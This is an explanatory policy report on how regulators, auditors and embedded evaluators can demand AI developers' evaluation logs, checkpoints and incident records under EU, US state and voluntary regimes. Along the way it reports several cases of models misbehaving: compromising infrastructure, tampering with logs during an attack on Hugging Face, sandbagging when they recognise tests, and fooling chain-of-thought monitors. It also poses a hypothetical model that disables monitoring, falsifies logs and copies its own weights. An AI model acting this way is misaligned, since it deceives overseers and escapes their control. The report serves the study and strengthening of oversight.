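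OpenAI has published one such comparison, using a test it built of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure. The rate at which the model did so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Either rate could mislead if OpenAI quoted it alone. The lower one is weak evidence of the risk inside the company's research environment, and the higher one exaggerates the risk to a ChatGPT user.

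After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and moved its checkpoints to restricted storage. That was sensible and preserves the evidence, but it also means that investigators who want to reproduce the model's behavior need OpenAI to give them access to the checkpoints.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike the car in the earlier cyclist example, AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. A genuine and complete test log can therefore give a false impression of how a model will act in ordinary use.

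Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An ordinary test would therefore have missed nearly half of the misbehavior that appeared after the passages were removed. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning to find this out. Evaluators with black-box access normally can't do that, because they can only send inputs and read outputs.

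The chain of thought shows only what the model writes down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8 percent of cases. Anthropic also analyzed the model's activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and found signs in 6.5 percent of cases that the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. That analysis needs white-box access, the ability to examine or alter a model's internals.

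The dispute between AISI and Anthropic is partly about this. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognize tests. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their transcripts can't show what they would do to a target they believed was real.

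With white-box access, an evaluator could suppress the model's internal signals of being in a test and see whether the 30 percent figure changed. Anthropic tried this on two other models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehavior. Suppressing one signal may disturb others, and Anthropic describes some of its own evidence from activations as weak. The result would still be better evidence than many more transcripts in which the model treats the scenario as a simulation.

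### How much access evaluators want

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, depending on how much a new model might change the risk:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs only | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
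| AL3 | All internals, including the ability to retrain it | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The proposed scheme also counts time as part of access. In 2025 AISI and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations in the scheme take more than 20 working days. An evaluator with two days can run a standard set of tests, but has little chance of designing a new test after seeing something odd.

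The levels can be used to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues matched these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. In May Apollo asked for at least the raw chain of thought, the activations, the relevant tools, versions with reduced safeguards and the ability to retrain the model. Apollo called this the state of the art, but it is close to AL3. If regulators agreed with Apollo, developers would have to provide as standard what Charnock and colleagues had suggested for the most serious cases.

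Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from wider access, though much of its evidence comes from the developers' own publications. Its most practical request is for parity, meaning that outside evaluators get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers unless the developer shows that the evaluators don't need it. The NRC similarly requires that resident inspectors get the same access as plant employees. A parity rule spares regulators from rewriting a list of methods every few months. But if a developer never examines its model's internals, the rule doesn't give outsiders access to them either, and it could discourage the developer from starting.

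Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels apply to an audit of the whole company. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the organisation as well as the model. Looking at the organisation matters because an evaluator with complete white-box access to OpenAI's research model would have learned nothing about the alert that staff set aside on 27 June. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which may take only days or weeks for an AI model.

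### What METR saw that the public did not

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers its models pose, with a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own use of them. METR also read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

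After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public monitoring appendix would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and saw no raw logs, which might have changed their view again, in either direction.

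Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the public might not hear about a review that a company had vetoed.

METR had more access for a second review, in November, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. The public report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.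 The public report fairly reflected the central estimate but left out the chance that the true figure was above two, which was the uncertainty that mattered most for judging whether the threshold had been crossed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that METR could and could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is respectable, particularly for a company that wants AI development to slow down. But outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

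### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Wider access creates more opportunities for theft and leaks. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could misuse a version of a model without safeguards, work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, or unintentionally pass know-how from one company to a competitor. They conclude that developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use.

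They wrote that in January, before developers disclosed the testing breaches. Several of the breaches involved models with weakened safeguards in environments that an outside firm had set up, and AISI had left internet access on in its own tests, as was then its standard practice. These breaches strengthen the objection for checkpoints. It applies much less to logs, because a transcript can't carry out an attack. AISI has since changed its practice, and Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

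The simplest protection is to have evaluators work at the developer's site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues add document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and a record of every file a visitor opens. Visitors can't take files away, but they can remember what they read. The developer can also see which files they open, and so learns what they suspect. That matters little in a routine audit but could spoil an investigation into whether the company had hidden an incident.

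Evaluators can also use white-box tools through a controlled connection, without receiving a copy of the parameters. This protects the developer's most valuable file from simple copying, although evaluators may still learn details of the design from the answers. They also have to trust that they are connected to the right model.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator, could protect both the developer and the regulator. The developer would put in its model, the regulator would add its test questions, and only an agreed result would come out. This would hide the model's parameters from the regulator and the questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to answer them. Charnock and colleagues caution that the technology still has to become more efficient for large computations, and that all parties have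 to be online at the same time. A hardware flaw could also expose the model or the questions.

A more basic drawback of mutual privacy is that if only a score leaves the enclave, the regulator still sees just a summary, though of a test it chose. It would not see a strange transcript that nobody had thought to ask about. Letting full transcripts out would solve this but reveal more about the model, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how much text the regulator can take away.

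Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. But when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An AI summary of that transcript might have repeated the mistake.

Incident records contain other people's secrets as well. Anthropic held back most of its breach transcripts to protect the organisations involved. The logs that Hugging Face analysed after the attack on its systems included stolen credentials. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an openly available model on its own servers, which also meant that none of the data left them. A regulator could similarly bring its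 own model to a developer's site to search the records. The files would stay in the building, and the regulator would not have to rely on the developer's AI to find the developer's mistakes.

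## What can AI regulators already demand to see?

A regulator can search a developer's incident records on site only if the law or the developer lets it in. The law may allow a regulator to receive reports, demand documents, test a model or enter a company's premises, and a regulator with one of these powers often lacks the others. For the most capable models, the European Commission can receive reports, demand documents and run tests, and it has some claim to a right of entry. California, New York and Illinois mainly receive reports. The American and British governments test models before release, but only because developers agree to it.

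### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year. Its power to evaluate models started on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

A separate article of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act makes developers write and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That is broad enough to cover an evaluation log or an incident record, as long as the Commission can connect it to one of the developer's duties. The developer still searches its own files, as Tesla did for NHTSA. If it gives an incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of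 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission test the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can test for compliance only if it has found the developer's documents insufficient. That condition doesn't apply when it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Such an investigation might follow a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

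The European Commission settled how much access it can demand in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), less than two weeks before enforcement began. It can ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, much like the rule for resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

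The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging of the Commission's access, so that the developer cannot learn what evaluators suspect by watching what they open. But this removes a record that could settle a later dispute over whether an evaluator had leaked or damaged something. The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing, and it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Since the best evaluators often work for the developers, this could rule out much of the available talent.

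In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what developers should record. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused to at the time, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories keep technical documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. They also send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Commission asks.

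This gives the Commission some raw records without an investigation. But five samples can easily miss behavior that appears in only some runs, as in the British hacking exercise described earlier. The Commission also relies on the developer to choose the samples at random, which it can partly check by asking for a much larger set later.

The code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the records for at least five years. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act itself,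 even if they haven't signed the code.

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials enter a developer's offices, but they may be able to do so when investigating products. *Article 75* (European Commission) gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, exclusive authority over certain AI systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added in July 2026, gives the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over those systems. Under general EU product law, such authorities can make unannounced inspections and enter business premises to obtain evidence. These powers would be of limited use, because most leading developers keep their engineers and internal records in the United States, where EU officials have no right to enter.

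There appears to be no public record of the Commission using its powers to demand information or evaluate models in the four months since enforcement began. It may have sent requests privately or preferred to start with the informal "structured dialogue" that the Act allows. The EU was already demanding access to Anthropic's Mythos for European cyber defence in spring 2026, before it could use these powers. Article 92 would not obviously help it secure that access, since it lets the Commission evaluate a model but not use it to protect banks.

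### California, New York and Illinois

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report "critical safety incidents". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

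| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
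| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| What the state receives about risks from internal use | A summary, every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | A summary, every three months or on a schedule the office agrees to | A summary, every three months or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
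| Records the developer must keep | Anything it redacts from published documents, for five years | The same | The same, plus the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years after |

The incident report is short. In all three states it covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was linked to the company's internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. NHTSA's crash form covers far more, yet Cruise left the dragging out of it.

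Many serious events will not count as critical safety incidents. An event qualifies if it causes a death or injury through stolen parameters or loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying event is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

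By that definition, developers probably did not have to report most of the 2026 break-ins, in which nobody is known to have been hurt. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to a reportable incident, because the agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could argue that the agents did so during a test, and a regulator could answer that the test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception. But the developer decides first whether an incident must be reported, so the state may never learn of a disputable case.

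The record-keeping duties are also weaker than they look. A developer must keep the full text of anything it redacts from a published document, but none of the three laws explicitly requires it to keep the evaluation log behind a summary. If it publishes the summary without redactions, it could delete the transcripts the next day. The text New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep their test results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. The amended version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text and left the duty out.

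None of the laws gives state officials an explicit right to demand the underlying data, test a model or inspect an office. New York's law leaves the most room to change this. The state's new office can consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, so it could perhaps require transcripts by regulation. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that it goes beyond "reporting".

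Illinois instead requires large developers to hire an independent private auditor every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes. The developer then sends the state a copy of the audit report, which it may redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version, so an auditor that the developer pays can see more than the attorney general. However, the Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state comes to hold them, so legislators seem to have expected that it sometimes would.

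State officials can get underlying records in other ways. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had seen an ignored alert could report it to the state. Attorneys general can often subpoena a company they suspect of breaking the law, and demand documents once they have sued. But they need a reason to suspect the company, and they may not find one in a four-item report.

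The fines are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $1.2 billion. All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which probably matters more. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so to prove a violation, a state would usually need to know what the developer's own records showed at the time.

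### How California is applying its law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This is partly meant to gather evidence for later laws, since legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

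California's system for relying on what developers report is much further along than its system for checking it. According to the report, the state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen the outside organisations that test models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That last recommendation is hard to carry out under the current Act, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no stated power to ask for the logs behind them.

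One of the report's writers has since joined that office, so the report's advice may well reach the people who apply the law. Another writer now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group works at OpenAI. The office's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, or whether the state has questioned any of them.

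### What government testers receive by agreement

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, with fewer than 200 staff.

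Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards removed, so that it can test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act in ways that are hard to control. This access is generous by the standards of the previous section. The center runs the tests itself, so it has its own evaluation logs and doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary. But it has no legal right to the developer's logs, incident records or internal messages, and the developer can withdraw at any time. A developer that found something alarming in a model could legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway.

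The center cannot block a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not trying to, though their reviews could influence when and how a model comes out. Neither the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 nor any bill in Congress has yet given the center power to compel access.

The UK AI Security Institute works in a similar way and also has no statutory power over developers. In September 2026 a dispute arose over which country should test new models first, which matters because there is little time for testing before a release. If another government had used the first half of the institute's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute could have done little more than run its standard tests. Both governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, but the developer would then have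 to support two teams at once.

So far these voluntary testers appear to have seen more raw records than any regulator has obtained under an AI law. Their access is fragile, but they could start work without waiting for legislation, and developers had reasons to help. Developers might be less willing to help if the same officials could also fine them.

### When an American inspector needs a warrant

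The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An inspector normally needs consent or a warrant to enter the private part of a workplace, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections.

The main exception to the warrant requirement is for closely regulated industries, whose owners can't expect much privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), about a search of a junkyard, the Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant.

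It is uncertain whether AI development would count as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Safety laws specific to AI developers are about a year old and mostly require documents. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court wrote that it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could never qualify because its regulation was recent. The Court also noted in *Patel* that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public. That is harder to say of AI development, which has produced software that has broken into several companies.

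A law that licensed AI developers and set detailed rules for inspections would have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge. Inspectors could hardly claim the exception under current state laws, which don't provide for inspections.

Even with this uncertainty, an agency can get a warrant for a routine safety inspection without evidence of a crime. It may only need to show that it chose the site under a neutral plan, and a judge can issue the warrant without warning the company. For documents, an agency with the legal authority can use a subpoena, which the company can challenge in court before it complies. The Constitution therefore doesn't prevent a state from demanding evaluation logs, but the legislatures haven't written that power into their AI laws.

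### The four powers, and one incident

| | Receive reports | Demand documents | Test the model | Enter premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, under Article 91 | Yes, under Article 92 | Probably for some products, but not under the rules for models |
| California | Yes | Not under SB 53 | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes | Not yet, but the office can consider more reporting duties | No | No |
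| Illinois, from 2027 | Yes | Only the redacted audit report, from 2028 | No | No, though the auditor may work on site |
| US testing agreements | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| UK testing agreements | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large American developer discover that a model they use to maintain their own software has switched off a monitoring tool, falsified log entries to hide this, and copied its own parameters to a rented server. Nobody is hurt. The model is also on sale in Europe, and the developer has signed the EU code.

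New York and Illinois should each have a report by 4 March, the Commission by 6 March and California by 16 March. The states' reports might be a hundred words long. In them, the developer would say that the model had deceived it, but would not have to mention that an engineer had dismissed an alert about the same monitor in January. Alternatively, the developer might decide that the copying did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and send the states nothing.

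The Commission could reply the same week and ask for the alerts, the falsified and original log entries, and the messages between the engineers. If it set a two-week deadline and the developer searched honestly, it could have the January alert before the end of March. It could then demand the same access as an employee to the exact checkpoint, to test whether the model would do it again. Consulting the board, adopting a decision and finding experts would probably delay that test until April or later.

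American government testers might have the checkpoint within days if the developer agreed to a request, so the agency with the least legal power could be the first to run the model. The developer could still withhold the engineers' messages from them. Illinois would not require an auditor until the following year.

The result would be quite different if the developer had used the model only internally, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so the Commission's right to ask about this one would be doubtful. The state laws cover internal use, but in the first month the developer might have to give regulators only three short statements that it had written itself.

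## Should outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

No American official has a legal right to work inside an AI company, but a few companies have voluntarily started to let outsiders in. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work there with access like an employee's. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), they are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei also conceded that Anthropic still chooses what its own reports include and omit.

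The commitment is the first step in a plan to slow AI development. If several companies agreed to slow down, each would want proof that its rivals had slowed down too. Amodei cites the supervisors stationed inside banks as a precedent. But bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic picks its evaluators and can ask them to leave.

### Anthropic's terms

Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Anthropic had promised evaluators desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could also publish key findings, including what access they had not received. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the arrangement was to be permanent, that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that the company would have no editorial control.

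*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after Amodei's essay, proposes that evaluators use internal systems directly, question staff, and read documents such as incident logs and transcripts of AI agents at work. An evaluator could then try to get past the company's monitoring system, ask the engineer who runs it about earlier failures, and check the answer against the incident log. The paper also recommends continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter.

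The access began on 15 October with a team from METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

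Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions. This is an improvement on the terms for METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to those earlier terms and expected different ones in future.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, came three weeks after the access began. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence for them. METR could disclose that fact, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

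METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies supply it with model access and tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Relying on a company's tokens is a mild form of dependence, which METR could reduce by paying for those it uses in its own research.

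### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internals).

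The published terms differ considerably from Anthropic's:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
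| What the company can remove from reports | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about models used only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce, and it must approve each person on the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. However, Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which is valuable because the public rarely learns when a company has refused to show something.

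The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. If Transluce found that another internal model behaved like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, but not the public.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can choose what to investigate within agreed limits. Goodfire's work is closer to a collaboration than a check, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

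Evaluators also have restricted contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the staff messaging tool. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

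Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that on-call staff saw an alert and decided to let a test continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule stops evaluators from publishing rumours as fact. But without access to Slack, Apollo may struggle to find messages that confirm the engineer's account, and an engineer who hasn't been approved may decide that talking isn't worth the trouble.

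OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. These terms are respectable for a pilot, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

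### Auditors by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article, summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

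The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a timetable. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

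The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor might check. Each company also writes its own standards, so it could pass by making them undemanding. The commitment to hire an auditor doesn't specify whether the auditor will see incident records or only a presentation about them. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its November pilots as fulfilling the accord, so a few months of limited access may be enough to satisfy it.

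An auditor hired by the company differs most from a government inspector when the company refuses to show something. Suppose each asks for staff messages about an ignored alert, and the company says no. The auditor can resign or, if the contract allows it, note the refusal in a report, and the company can then hire somebody else. An inspector with legal powers can seek a court order or a fine, and the company can't replace the inspector. An inspector who visits several companies can also notice if one records far fewer incidents than the others.

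A company can let in a hired auditor within weeks, without waiting for Congress, and its staff may speak more openly to someone who can't fine their employer. A private firm can also usually pay specialists more than a government agency can. But the comparison of state and federal bank examiners described earlier suggests that an assessor's employer can affect the result, and the effect may well be larger when that employer is the company under review.

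### Proposals for a law

In November, Amodei asked for embedded evaluators to become part of federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI can speed up its own development, and slower progress generally. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

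Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, and the company said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

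By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

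| | Who would assess the developer | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November principles | Evaluators inside the company, plus outside testers and auditors | Block risky training |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
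| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under the new regulator | Refuse approval, without which a developer could not release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations under the new regulator | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to resident inspection at nuclear plants. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people, which would give them a reason to want problems found early. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators might not arrive until September 2028, when the models they were meant to inspect would be long out of date.

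A power to block dangerous models does little against a developer that withholds its records, because the government may need those records to show that a model is dangerous. This problem is most serious in Anthropic's leaked bill, which would require officials to convince a court that catastrophe was imminent before they could stop a model. The best evidence would probably be in the developer's own logs.

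Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, puts the pressure on the developer instead. If the developer withheld its test logs, the regulator could refuse approval, and the developer would lose money every day it waited. But approval at release would do less about a model the developer uses only internally. The research model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, would never have needed approval.

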